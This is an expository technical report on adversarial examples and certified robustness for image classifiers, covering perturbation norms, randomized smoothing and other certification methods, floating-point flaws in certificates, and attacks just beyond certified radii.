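# Visible adversarial perturbations beyond a model's certified robustness radius

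## What a robustness certificate promises

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model answer wrongly. The best-studied case is the image classifier, a program (now usually a neural network) that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "hermit crab". Researchers can usually take a picture that an ordinary network labels correctly and make the network change its label by shifting pixel values by amounts too small for anyone to see. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no alteration up to a stated size will change the model's label. The proof does not cover larger alterations. Many of these are plainly visible, and some turn the picture into a picture of something else, so a new label may be either an error or correct.

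Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a label of their choosing, and got AlexNet, an early network, to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". For every network and picture they tried, they found a misclassified copy that was hard to tell from the original. The definition has barely changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from two inputs that look identical, are a very small distance apart, and get different answers.

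### Norms and the threat model

An image reaches the classifier as a list of numbers, x. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). A perturbation, δ, is a second list of the same length, added to the first. A norm boils δ down to one number for its size, and two norms dominate the field:

l2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

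l-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that switching one greyscale pixel from full-on to full-off has size 1.0 in both the l2 and l-infinity norms. The two norms differ when the change is spread across more of the image. Darkening all 150,528 values by 0.01 has an l-infinity norm of only 0.01 but an l2 norm of about 3.9.

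A threat model states what the defender assumes about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In most work on adversarial robustness, the attacker wants any wrong label, knows everything about the network, and can add to an image any perturbation δ whose norm is at most ε. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that some such limit is necessary, because an attacker with no limit could substitute a different image, and because nobody can test a claim of robustness that has no stated conditions. Under their resulting rule for attack papers, an adversarial example of l2 norm 3 is useful knowledge about a system but does not refute a claim of robustness up to norm 1.5.

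### Why a small norm came to stand for "looks the same"

The perturbation budget is meant to guarantee that the correct label does not change. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that an imperceptible change does not normally alter what a picture shows, so a classifier that changes its answer must be wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave this idea a more definite basis in the precision of image files. Ordinary image files store 8 bits per value and discard any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes. A bound on the l-infinity norm is the natural way to express this limit, because it caps how much any single value can change.

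The same paper explains how such small changes can matter. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the score by ε × m × n. With 150,528 values and a single 8-bit step, the shift is about 590 times the average weight size, while the perturbation's l-infinity norm is still 1/255. Goodfellow and colleagues used a perturbation of that norm to change a network's label for a photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection used as a standard test.

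Later authors kept the norm and acknowledged its weakness. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity. They adopted the l-infinity ball as a natural choice and left better notions of similarity to future research. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly.

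A perturbation with a small enough norm leaves an image looking the same, but a perturbation that is hard to see can still have a large norm. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel. A viewer would hardly notice the shift, but for most images it is a large perturbation in any of the usual lp norms. Two perturbations with the same norm can also differ in how they change what a viewer sees. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, using a perturbation of l2 norm 19. When they instead added random noise of the same norm to the original, the picture still showed a goldfinch.

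Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a metric that fixes this is no easier than classifying the images in the first place. Under such a metric, every image with the same correct label would lie closer than any image with a different one, so anyone who had it could always label a new picture correctly by copying the label of its nearest known neighbour. Carlini and colleagues still defend the norm-bounded threat model on practical grounds. They call it "highly limited", but it is precise, and a model that fails against tiny perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. That supports treating robustness to small perturbations as a minimum test, but gives no reason to think that passing it is enough.

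### The certificate and its limits

Write F(x) for the label that the model returns on input x. A certificate of radius r at x is a proof that

F(x + δ) = F(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ < r.

The proof covers all such perturbations, including those that no known attack would find. This is its advantage over testing, but it holds only under narrow conditions.

A robustness certificate applies to only one input. Any other picture needs its own certificate, with its own radius, and may not get one. Researchers therefore summarise a model by its certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test pictures that it labels correctly and that have a certificate of radius r or more.

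A robustness certificate is stated for one norm. An l2 certificate also gives a guarantee in l-infinity, but its radius is smaller by a factor of √n, where n is the number of input values, because an attacker can make a small change to every value. On a 224 by 224 colour picture, an l2 certificate of radius 1 protects against uniform changes of up to 1/388, about two thirds of a single 8-bit step. Rotations and shifts mostly fall outside the certified balls in both norms.

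The guarantee holds up to a single radius, r. Beyond r, the model's answer may change immediately or never, and the formula does not determine which.

The formula has F on both sides and does not include the correct label, so the certificate guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, whether or not it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, not the distance to the nearest adversarial example, as it is commonly described. They imagine a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class with 75% of the vote. Every input gets a certificate, even though the classifier is useless. Certified accuracy avoids this problem only because a test set includes the correct labels. A system in use has no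 such labels, and the image it receives may already have been manipulated.

### Four distances

The rest of this report uses four distances from a given picture. The certified radius is the perturbation size up to which a proof guarantees that the model's answer won't change. The true robust radius is the distance to the nearest input that the model answers differently. The visibility threshold is the size at which people begin to notice a given kind of perturbation. The label-change distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that would make people give the picture a different label. Tramèr and colleagues' definition excludes pictures that have only become unreadable.

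A valid certified radius can never exceed the true robust radius. No other ordering among these radii, the label-change distance and the visibility threshold is guaranteed, as a toy example shows. Take a grey patch of 100 by 100 values, all equal to 0.6, and let the correct label be "light" if the average is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. The smallest change in l2 norm that makes the patch dark lowers every value by 0.1. Its norm is 0.1 × √10,000 = 10, which is the label-change distance. If we assume for this example that people first notice an even darkening at 0.02 per value, the visibility threshold for this kind of change is 0.02 × √10,000 = 2.

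A model might also judge by the average but use the wrong cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.59, its true robust radius is 1, and an attacker can flip its answer by darkening the patch too slightly for anyone to see. This is the classic adversarial example. With a cutoff of 0.55, the true robust radius is 5. The change that flips the answer is now visible, but the patch is still light, so the model is still wrong. Both are sensitivity errors, because the answer changed although the correct label had not. With a cutoff of 0.30, the true robust radius is 30. If an attacker darkens the patch by between 10 and 30, people call it dark but the model still answers "light". This is the opposite fault, an invariance error. A certificate of radius 20 would be valid for this model, but the range of changes it covers would include many such errors.

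A change can be large enough to alter the correct label but too small to see. If the patch starts at 0.505, a change of norm 0.5 makes it dark by the rule, well below the assumed visibility threshold of 2. That threshold also depends on the kind of change. One black pixel in the even grey patch has a norm of only 0.6 but would probably be noticed immediately.

Real models can also have certified radii larger than the label-change distance. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digits, with certificates at an l-infinity norm of 0.4 for 87% of test digits. They altered digits by hand within that bound, and human labellers saw a different digit in 88% of cases. The model agreed with the labellers on 12% of the altered images. Its certificates were sound, but they guaranteed that the prediction would stay the same even under changes that altered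 the correct label.

The true robust radius is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and the label-change distance is the length of the shortest one that changes the label. A longer perturbation may still leave the answer or the label unchanged, as in the noisy goldfinch example.

### How certificates are made

An exact method, also called complete, settles whether any perturbation below a given size changes the answer. For neural networks that problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm avoids running times that explode in the worst case. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe the usual compromise in current verifiers, which split the problem into branches and use quick approximate bounds to discard most of them. A conservative method, also called sound but incomplete,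 gives only the approximate bound. When it issues a certificate, the certificate holds. When it declines, the input may be fragile, or it may be robust in a way that the method cannot establish. The three families below are all conservative in this sense. (Cullen and colleagues call interval methods "exact", but there the word marks a proof that holds with certainty, as opposed to one that holds with high probability.)

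Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing network by running many copies of a picture through it, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returning the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation within a certain l2 radius can change the winning label, and that this radius grows with the noise level and the winner's lead. They used 100 copies to pick the likely winner and 100,000 more to estimate its share of the vote, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. Because the share is an estimate, the guarantee is statistical, with at most a 0.1% chance that a stated radius is too large. The procedure abstains if the vote is too close. The method works with any network design, but the certificate covers only the label chosen by the vote, not the network's own answer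 on the clean picture.

Interval bound propagation works in l-infinity. It replaces each pixel value with an interval of plus or minus ε around it and passes the resulting box through the network one layer at a time. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix W and adds b, the box's centre μ becomes Wμ + b and its half-width r becomes |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. An increasing activation function is applied to the two ends of each interval. The image is certified if, at the last layer, the lowest possible score of the model's label is above the highest possible score of every other label. The boxes are larger than necessary because they don't record how values depend on each other. If two units both copy a pixel that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many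 layers, this slack can make the bound too loose to be useful. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that penalising the worst case in the box during training can keep a network's boxes tight. Their networks reached a certified accuracy of about 92% on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, but only 32% on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 test set at 8/255. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) still uses the technique for lower bounds on the gaps between class scores, and Melis and colleagues report that the best current training methods combine it with ordinary adversarial examples.

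Lipschitz methods limit how fast the classifier's scores can change as the input changes. If a score f cannot change by more than K per unit of l2 distance, and the sign of f decides between two classes, then no perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/K can change the answer. With more classes, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii found by comparing the predicted class with each of the others. The constant K for a network is at most the product of its layers' constants. This product is easy to compute but often far too high. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, even if no real input is stretched by the full factor of 2 in every layer. Building the network from operations that preserve length avoids this problem, because every layer's constant is then 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains such networks with up to two billion parameters. Their certificates hold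 with certainty and need no sampling.

None of these methods finds the true robust radius of a large network. Proofs give a lower bound and, as Carlini and Wagner note, attacks give an upper bound, since the radius can be no larger than the perturbation used in a successful attack. A failed attack doesn't prove that the network is robust at the radius tested. Gowal and colleagues show an MNIST "eight" for which a strong search at radius 0.1, with 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, found no successful attack. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same radius that made the network classify the image as a "two".

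### A common scale

An l2 norm is hard to interpret without knowing n, the number of values in the image. Dividing the norm by √n gives the root-mean-square change per value, and multiplying that by 255 converts it to steps of an ordinary 8-bit image. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √n is about 388.

| l2 norm | 28 × 28 grey (MNIST) | 32 × 32 colour (CIFAR-10) | 224 × 224 colour (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
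| 1 | 9.1 steps | 4.6 steps | 0.7 steps |
| 2 | 18 steps | 9.2 steps | 1.3 steps |
| 10 | 91 steps | 46 steps | 6.6 steps |
| 40 | impossible | 184 steps | 26 steps |

Szegedy and colleagues already reported their results as this average. The perturbations in their AlexNet examples averaged 0.0065 per value, or 1.7 steps, which would be an l2 norm of about 2.5 at 224 by 224 pixels.

Certified radii on ImageNet correspond to small changes in pixel values. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3, where a radius of 3 allows an average change of about two steps (2/255) per value. Hu and colleagues, whose guarantee is stricter, reached 41.2% at 36/255 (about a tenth of a step per value) and 22.4% at 1. Changing every value in the image by one step has a norm of about 1.5, which is already outside a certificate of radius 1. A perturbation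 can therefore be well past the certified radius and still be invisible.

The average does not show how a change is distributed. A change with a norm of 10 can be a faint shift of 6 or 7 steps across the whole picture, or a white square, 6 pixels on a side, on a black background.

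## Proofs: where the guarantee stops

Any classifier that can return two different labels has to switch between them somewhere. If a picture that the model labels "goldfinch" is gradually blended into one that it labels "hermit crab", the label changes at some point along the way. Because pixel values stay between 0 and 1, the distance to that point in a 224 by 224 colour picture is at most √150,528, or about 388, in the l2 norm, and at most 1 in l-infinity. Only a model that gives every input the same label has an unlimited true robust radius. Even a correct model must change its label at some point, because enough editing can turn a picture of a goldfinch into a picture of a hermit crab.

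A finite certified radius is not a sign of a fault. The radius may depend on the model, but also on the proof method, the computing time, and how close images of different things are to each other.

### What the votes can prove

Randomized smoothing is the clearest case, because Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how large a radius its votes support. Let f be the base network, whose votes on noisy copies decide the smoothed model's answer, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Write pA for the share of noisy copies that f labels A, the winner, and pB for the share of the runner-up, B. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the certified l2 radius

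R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With only two classes, pB = 1 − pA. The Gaussian is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − pA) = −Φ⁻¹(pA), and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

The two-class proof starts with an attacker who adds a perturbation δ to x, so the vote runs over noisy copies centred on x + δ instead of x. The proof assumes only that the base classifier f gives the label A to a share pA of the noisy copies around x. The guarantee must hold for every base classifier with that property, so the proof uses the one that gives A the fewest votes around x + δ.

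For a noisy picture z, the ratio of its probability density under noise around x + δ to its density under noise around x is exp(δ·z/σ² + a constant). This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst-case classifier has to assign A to a region that holds a share pA of the noisy copies of x. A gets the fewest votes around x + δ when that region consists of the points with the lowest ratio, which are those farthest in the direction opposite to δ. The region is then everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x, so the worst-case classifier is linear. This step is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the best test of which of two distributions a sample came from.

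The rest is a one-dimensional calculation. Measured along δ, the copies around x + δ have mean ‖δ‖₂ and standard deviation σ, so the share that still falls on A's side is

lowest possible share for A = Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

The worst-case probability of class A is more than a half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(pA). With more than two classes, the worst case has a second flat boundary, with class B on its far side, and A and B are equally probable when ‖δ‖₂ equals the R of the general formula.

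*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) derives the same radius another way. For any base network, Φ⁻¹(vote share) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance. Smoothing is therefore a Lipschitz method in which the noise, rather than the design of the layers, limits the rate of change. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) credits Cohen and colleagues with the first provably optimal certificate. Earlier proofs for smoothing gave smaller radii for the same votes.

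Suppose σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99. Then R = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16, and the formula for the worst case gives these shares:

| l2 norm of the perturbation | Lowest possible share for A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 1.16 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 25% |
| 2.0 | 5% |
| 3.0 | 0.01% |

The worst case deteriorates fast. At norm 2.0, less than twice the certified radius, A might keep only about one vote in twenty.

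### What the votes leave open

Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares pA and pB alone. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same pA and pB whose smoothed version's prediction changes (Theorem 2). The linear classifier from the proof is an example.

For any given perturbation beyond R, the theorem shows that some classifier fails on it, but not that a particular classifier fails just past R. In the worked example, running the same calculation in the opposite direction gives the highest share that A could have at norm 2.0, which is practically 100%. The votes at x are therefore consistent with anything from a heavy defeat for A to a nearly unanimous win at that norm.

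Cohen and colleagues give examples in which the certified radius R equals the true robust radius and in which it falls far below it. If the base classifier is a two-class linear one, smoothing leaves its answers unchanged and R equals the true robust radius, so some perturbation just larger than R changes the answer. At the other extreme, the certified radius can be arbitrarily small while the true robust radius is infinite. Suppose the input is a single number, σ = 1, and the base classifier returns B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, noisy copies land in the B interval 46% of the time, so A wins with 54% and the certified radius is only 0.1. But noisy copies are most likely to land in that interval when x = 0, so moving x in either direction only increases A's lead, and the smoothed model answers A for every input.

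Real networks fall somewhere between these two cases, and the theorems don't determine where. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet model, their attack often failed even with perturbations well beyond the certified radius.

### The sampling limit

The formula needs pA, but N noisy copies give only a lower bound on it, which is wrong with probability at most α. Even if all N votes agree, which happens with probability pA^N, they rule out only values of pA for which pA^N is below α. The highest possible lower bound is therefore α^(1/N). With the usual N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993, and *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the resulting radius as 3.8115 when σ = 1.

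This procedure therefore cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ for any picture, even if the network returns the same label for every input and so has no adversarial examples. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 1.91. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, the model at that noise level had a certified accuracy of 29% at radius 1.5 and 0% at radius 2.0. The zero is an artefact of the method, since no vote could have produced a certificate at that radius. Another model, with σ = 1, still reached 19% at radius 2.0. More noise raises the ceiling but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.

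Drawing more samples hardly increases the certified radius. Certifying a radius of 5σ would require about 24 million noisy copies of an image, all classified the same way. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported, this would take more than seven hours for one ImageNet picture.

Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes significantly more samples. The second objection is weaker, because for a unanimous vote the number of samples needed for a given radius grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Going from one failure in a thousand to one in a million therefore takes twice as many. But no number of samples brings the rate to zero, so smoothing is unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute.

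Sampling also weakens the guarantee inside the certified radius. The certificate applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise, but a deployed system takes a finite sample and abstains if the result is too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays slightly within R can push the vote towards an even split and make the model abstain at a high rate without changing its ideal answer. They suggest certifying the smaller radius within which the winner keeps a set lead. In the worked example, A is guaranteed at least 60% of the vote only up to a norm of 1.04.

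### The price of another norm

R is an l2 radius, and the l-infinity radius it guarantees is much smaller. On a 224 by 224 colour picture, a certificate of radius 1 covers a change of the full 255 steps to one value, 25 steps to each of 100 values, or 8 steps to each of 1,000 values. If every value changes by the same amount, the certificate covers only about 0.66 of a step per value.

Smoothing is far from certifying a typical l-infinity target. By the same conversion, covering a change of 8/255 in every value would require an l2 radius of 12.2. Under the sampling limit, even with a unanimous vote, that radius needs noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the distance from black to white.

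Converting an l-infinity certificate to an l2 certificate is just as lossy. An l2 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on one input value, so an l-infinity certificate of 8/255 guarantees an l2 radius of only 8/255, or 0.031, although it covers some perturbations whose l2 norm is 12.2.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) largely rules out doing better in l-infinity with another kind of noise. It considers a wide class of smoothing noise that changes each input value independently, and the lp norms with p above 2, of which l-infinity is the limiting case. The largest lp radius certifiable from the vote shares shrinks with the number of input values n at least as fast as 1/n^(1/2 − 1/p). For l-infinity that is 1/√n, the same loss as in converting an ordinary Gaussian certificate, so Gaussian noise is already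 the best choice up to a constant factor. Noise drawn uniformly from an l1 or l-infinity ball does even worse.

The bound is for a given noise level, and larger images can tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues show a photograph of a hummingbird at two resolutions with the same σ, and the bird is easy to see only in the larger one. If an image has twice the height and width, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so the model can use twice the σ and certify twice the l2 radius. But darkening every pixel by the same amount also produces twice the l2 norm in the larger image, so the guarantee per pixel at best stays the same. In practice, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* that l2 radii are about the same on data sets with very different image sizes, so the l-infinity radii shrink as images get larger.

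Li and colleagues' own method eases the limit by also smoothing the base network with a second kind of noise and using both vote shares. This rules out many of the base classifiers that the first vote alone had allowed, including some of the worst. If the base network makes essentially no errors on a fixed share of the noisy copies, those with the least noise, then the certified l2 radius is at least 0.02σ√n for large enough n, or about 7.8σ for a 224 by 224 colour picture, and the l-infinity radius no longer shrinks with picture size. They found signs that this assumption may hold for a significant portion of ImageNet pictures. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proves growth at the same rate from a slightly weaker assumption. Neither proof accounts for the sampling limit. The preprint version of *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*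 reports that sampling error quickly suppresses the growth, though the radii stay larger than the standard ones.

In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) split a picture into two interleaved half-size pictures, smooth each one separately and add up the votes. The radius becomes (σ/√2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA of the first half) + Φ⁻¹(pA of the second half)). If the networks do as well on the halves as one network does on the whole, the radius grows by a factor of √2. This gain is useful, but it is constant and does not change the rate at which the limit tightens.

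Xia and colleagues, citing an earlier bound, also describe the l2 radius as shrinking like 1/√n, but this holds only if the total length of the noise stays fixed, as in their own plot, which sets σ = 1/√n. The bound multiplies 5/√n by the typical length of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, that length grows like √n, so the two factors cancel and the ceiling on the radius stays at about 5σ for any picture size.

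### Half the distance to a different picture

The limits so far all come from a method of proof. Another limit comes from the images themselves and applies to every method and every norm. Suppose two inputs a distance D apart have different correct labels, and a model labels both correctly with certified radii r₁ and r₂. If r₁ + r₂ were greater than D, some point on the line between the inputs would lie inside both certified balls, and the model would have to give that point both labels, which is impossible. So r₁ + r₂ ≤ D, and if one radius exceeds D/2, the other must be smaller than D/2 by at least as much.

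A classifier can reach this limit. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) notes that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest known example is robust at each example up to half the smallest distance between differently labelled examples. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove a version of this result for whole classes in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. Suppose every two classes are at least 2r apart and the classifier picks the class with the nearest member. An input that belongs to a class is at distance 0 from it and at least 2r from any other. Moving the input by less than r changes each of these distances by less than r, so the right class stays nearest.

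Yang and colleagues measured the l-infinity distance between the closest training pictures with different labels in four data sets, after removing a few duplicated or very noisy pictures from two of them. The data sets include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Data set | Smallest distance D | D/2 | Perturbation size usual in tests |
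|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

On these figures, a classifier could be both accurate and robust at the perturbation sizes that researchers normally test, and Yang and colleagues conclude that current models are weak because of how people train them. But the distances are only between pictures in a data set. Other pictures that also have correct labels lie between them, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that whole classes may be closer together than their samples are.

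In Tramèr and colleagues' hand-altered MNIST pictures, the distance D between the original and the altered version is at most 0.4 wherever labellers saw a new digit, so a model that classifies both correctly cannot have certificates above 0.2 at both. ImageNet pictures seem to allow larger certificates. The goldfinch and the pineapple that replaced it are 19 apart in the l2 norm, which allows certificates of up to 9.5 at both, but Cohen and colleagues' certificates reached 3 for only 12% of pictures. There may be closer pairs, but for now the method and the model appear to keep ImageNet certificates small.

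The pixel range alone sets an absolute ceiling on certified radii in l-infinity. Every value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of middle grey, so a perturbation of l-infinity norm 0.5 or less can turn any picture into the same uniform grey square. If two pictures both had certificates of radius above 0.5, the grey square would lie inside both, and the model would have to give both pictures the same label. A model that labels a goldfinch and a hermit crab differently therefore cannot have such certificates for both. The l2 ceiling is far looser, because the grey square can be up to 194 away in l2 distance from a 224 by 224 colour picture.

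The D/2 argument also helps clarify the scope of Kumar and colleagues' result. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves that a two-layer network built from l-infinity distances can be certified at radius r on every example in a data set whose classes are 2r apart, whatever the image size. The 1/√n loss therefore comes from smoothing and is not inherent to neural networks. The network in the proof stores every example, though, and the proof offers little guidance on how to certify a new photograph.

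### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

All of these proofs treat pixel values, weights and scores as exact real numbers. Computers store them in floating point, with a limited number of digits, and round after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 instead of 1. A certificate that is correct in exact arithmetic can therefore be false for the network as the computer runs it.

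In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) describe an attack that exploits floating-point rounding. It finds the direction in which the decision boundary is closest, takes a step of almost exactly the certified radius, and then searches many neighbouring floating-point values for one that crosses the boundary. In one test, they found perturbations that changed the answers of a small MNIST network, then ran a verifier at the same radii. The verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 cases. Against smoothed MNIST models, the attack succeeded up to 21% of the time, although sampling error should account for at most 0.1%.

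Much of this success also depends on rounding in the norm of the perturbation. For linear classifiers trained on MNIST, the attack worked on up to 23% of images when the norm was computed ordinarily, but on no more than 0.16% when Jin and colleagues required a guaranteed upper bound on the norm. The radius can also be overstated by a tiny amount, in the 13th decimal place for one MNIST image. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius still doesn't restore the guarantee, because the error grows with the number of operations and the size of the numbers. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier that fails even 0.1 inside its computed radius. They recommend interval arithmetic, which carries guaranteed lower and upper bounds through every step. It cut their attack's success rate against random linear classifiers from as much as 50% to zero.

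Voráček and Hein found a deeper problem with smoothing. Its proof relies on the fact that many noisy copies of x could equally well be noisy copies of x + δ, so votes at one point carry information about the other. But in floating point, the sum of a pixel value and noise often bears traces of the original value in its last digits. They wrote a one-line classifier that checks for such traces by subtracting 210/255 from its input, adding it back and testing whether the result is unchanged. With σ = 0.5, noisy copies of 210/255 passed every time, and the standard calculation gave a certified radius of 1.26. Noisy copies of 0, only 0.82 away, passed just 46% of the time, so the smoothed classifier's answer changed within the certified radius.

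Voráček and Hein extended the trick to whole pictures. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures sorted into two groups, their classifier has a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3, even though every picture has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Nobody would train such a network by accident, but a dishonest supplier could build one to pass an inspection, which Voráček and Hein compare to carmakers building diesel cars to detect emissions tests. Their corrected smoothing procedure prevents these false certificates with almost no extra computation, and it gives nearly the same certificates as before for the ordinary networks they tried.

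They also expected rounding errors in Lipschitz networks to be very small. Murray (2026) tested this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, using a formally verified certifier that works in exact arithmetic. For three normally trained networks, he found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search around every certified test picture found none at the radii people use in practice. He then added a bias of a million to each unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the next layer. In theory this changes almost nothing, and accuracy only fell from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the rounding errors grew about a millionfold, and 24 of the 9,549 pictures with certificates at radius 0.3 had a picture within that distance that the network labelled differently. The same change made 7.9% of the certificates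 on CIFAR-10 false.

Rounding errors are many orders of magnitude too small to explain much about why an honestly trained model changes its answer under a visible perturbation. They matter when the model's supplier has a reason to cheat. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) present networks that behave well in the verifier's arithmetic but switch to other behaviour when the deployed hardware adds numbers in a different order or at a different precision. None of the verifiers they tested detected the switch. To prevent false certificates, Murray bounds how far rounding can move the network's scores anywhere within the certified ball, and adds that amount to the lead the top score needs for a certificate. His certifier rejects every false certificate he had found and takes only milliseconds per picture. Of the five image and tabular data sets he tried, only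 CIFAR-10 lost a notable share of its certificates, and extra measurements before deployment recovered most of those.

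## Attack experiments just outside the certified radius

A certificate and a successful attack give lower and upper bounds on the true robust radius. If a picture has a certified radius of 0.6 and an attacker finds a perturbation of norm 1.1 that changes the model's answer, the smallest perturbation that changes it has a norm between 0.6 and 1.1. The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, for example, reports the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, at a given radius. The share on which the model is both correct and robust at that radius is at least the certified accuracy and at most the AutoAttack figure.

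A failed search does not change either bound. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) examines certificates for a network that estimates the rotation of handwritten digits. For 18 inputs, a search out to a radius of 5.0 found no violation, and the paper calls these certificates "definitively sound". But only the proof can establish soundness, since a better search might have found a violation.

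### Within twice the certified radius

Cohen and colleagues attacked one of their own smoothed ImageNet models, with noise of σ = 0.25. They took pictures that the model labelled correctly and certified at some radius R, allowing a 1% chance of error in each certificate instead of their usual 0.1%. They then searched for a perturbation that changed the model's answer, and found one within 1.5R for 17% of the pictures and within 2R for 53%.

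The attack was a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that most increases the network's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed ball. Cohen and colleagues used 20 steps of length 0.1 and estimated each direction from 1,000 noisy copies of the image.

A stronger attack might have succeeded more often. This one increased the base network's average error on noisy copies, but the smoothed model's answer changes only if another label wins the vote. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged this mismatch and left effective attacks on smoothing to future work. The step length also limited the attack. Twenty steps of 0.1 cover a distance of at most 2.0, so for the pictures with the largest certificates, a search that starts at the original picture must move in an almost straight line to reach the edge of the 2R ball. The results show that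 at least 53% of the pictures have a true robust radius below 2R (leaving aside the 1% error allowance), but they give no upper bound for the other 47%.

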